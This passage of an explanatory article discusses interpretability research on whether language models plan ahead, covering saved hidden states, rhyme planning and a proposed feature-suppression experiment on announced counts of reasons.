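| A blank line and the first token of the original paragraph | 0.62 |
| A blank line and the first two tokens | 0.30 |
| The saved hidden states at the blank line | 0.21 |

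The hidden states were therefore slightly more useful than the first two tokens of the paragraph. Two tokens may be enough to name a simple topic, so the states could have done this well without containing any detail. In informal trials with more complex topics, the saved states kept only part of the subject. A paragraph about storing alternative energy became one about alternative energy in general, and one about recent findings in astrophysics became one about recent advances in artificial intelligence.

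The request had already named both topics, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chose what to write about. It also tests whether the saved states are enough to guide a paragraph when the model has no other context. In an ordinary document, the model can still use the request and earlier paragraphs. If someone changed only the hidden states at the blank line, the model might get the topic from the request again, much as most of Ma and Rui's models get the rhyme from the first line.

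### How far the results extend to documents

These experiments weaken the argument that language models can't plan because they generate text from front to back. At least one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. But it did this within a line of verse, which is far shorter than the text between an announcement of three reasons and the third reason, or between a table of contents and the last section.

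A rhyme is also a simpler goal than a reason in a list. It is a single word in a roughly predictable position, whereas a reason can take many forms and may not be represented by any single feature in the hidden states. Planning ahead also matters more for a rhyme, because a missed rhyme spoils the couplet immediately, while a weak reason still looks like part of the list.

Hanna and Ameisen found that models used different mechanisms for choosing grammatical articles and for writing rhyming couplets. They suggest that models learn to plan in one kind of task at a time, depending on how much planning improves their predictions. If they are right, a model that plans rhymes very well may still not plan essays, so a study of documents would have to look for such plans directly.

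The models in these studies are smaller or older than the best current ones. Planning generally increased with size within the Qwen-3 family, so newer models may plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training on a model's own output could encourage planning, since the model then has to continue from its early mistakes. For example, having to continue after wrongly announcing "three" items could train it to choose the number more carefully, although they didn't test this.

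The experiment with "a" and "an" suggests a way to test announced counts. A tester could choose a request that the model usually answers by announcing three reasons, including that the staff have agreed to the shift. The tester would look for features related to this reason that are active just before the model writes the number, then suppress them.

If the model no longer gave the reason about the staff, that would be evidence of forward planning. If it also became less likely to write "three" and more likely to write "two", that would be evidence of backward planning. The tester should also suppress unrelated features, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The topic should have few good reasons, because otherwise the model could replace the missing reason with another and still write "three".

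The intervention might be most informative if it removed the reason but left "three" just as likely. That would mean the model had represented a particular reason without using it to choose the number. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this.
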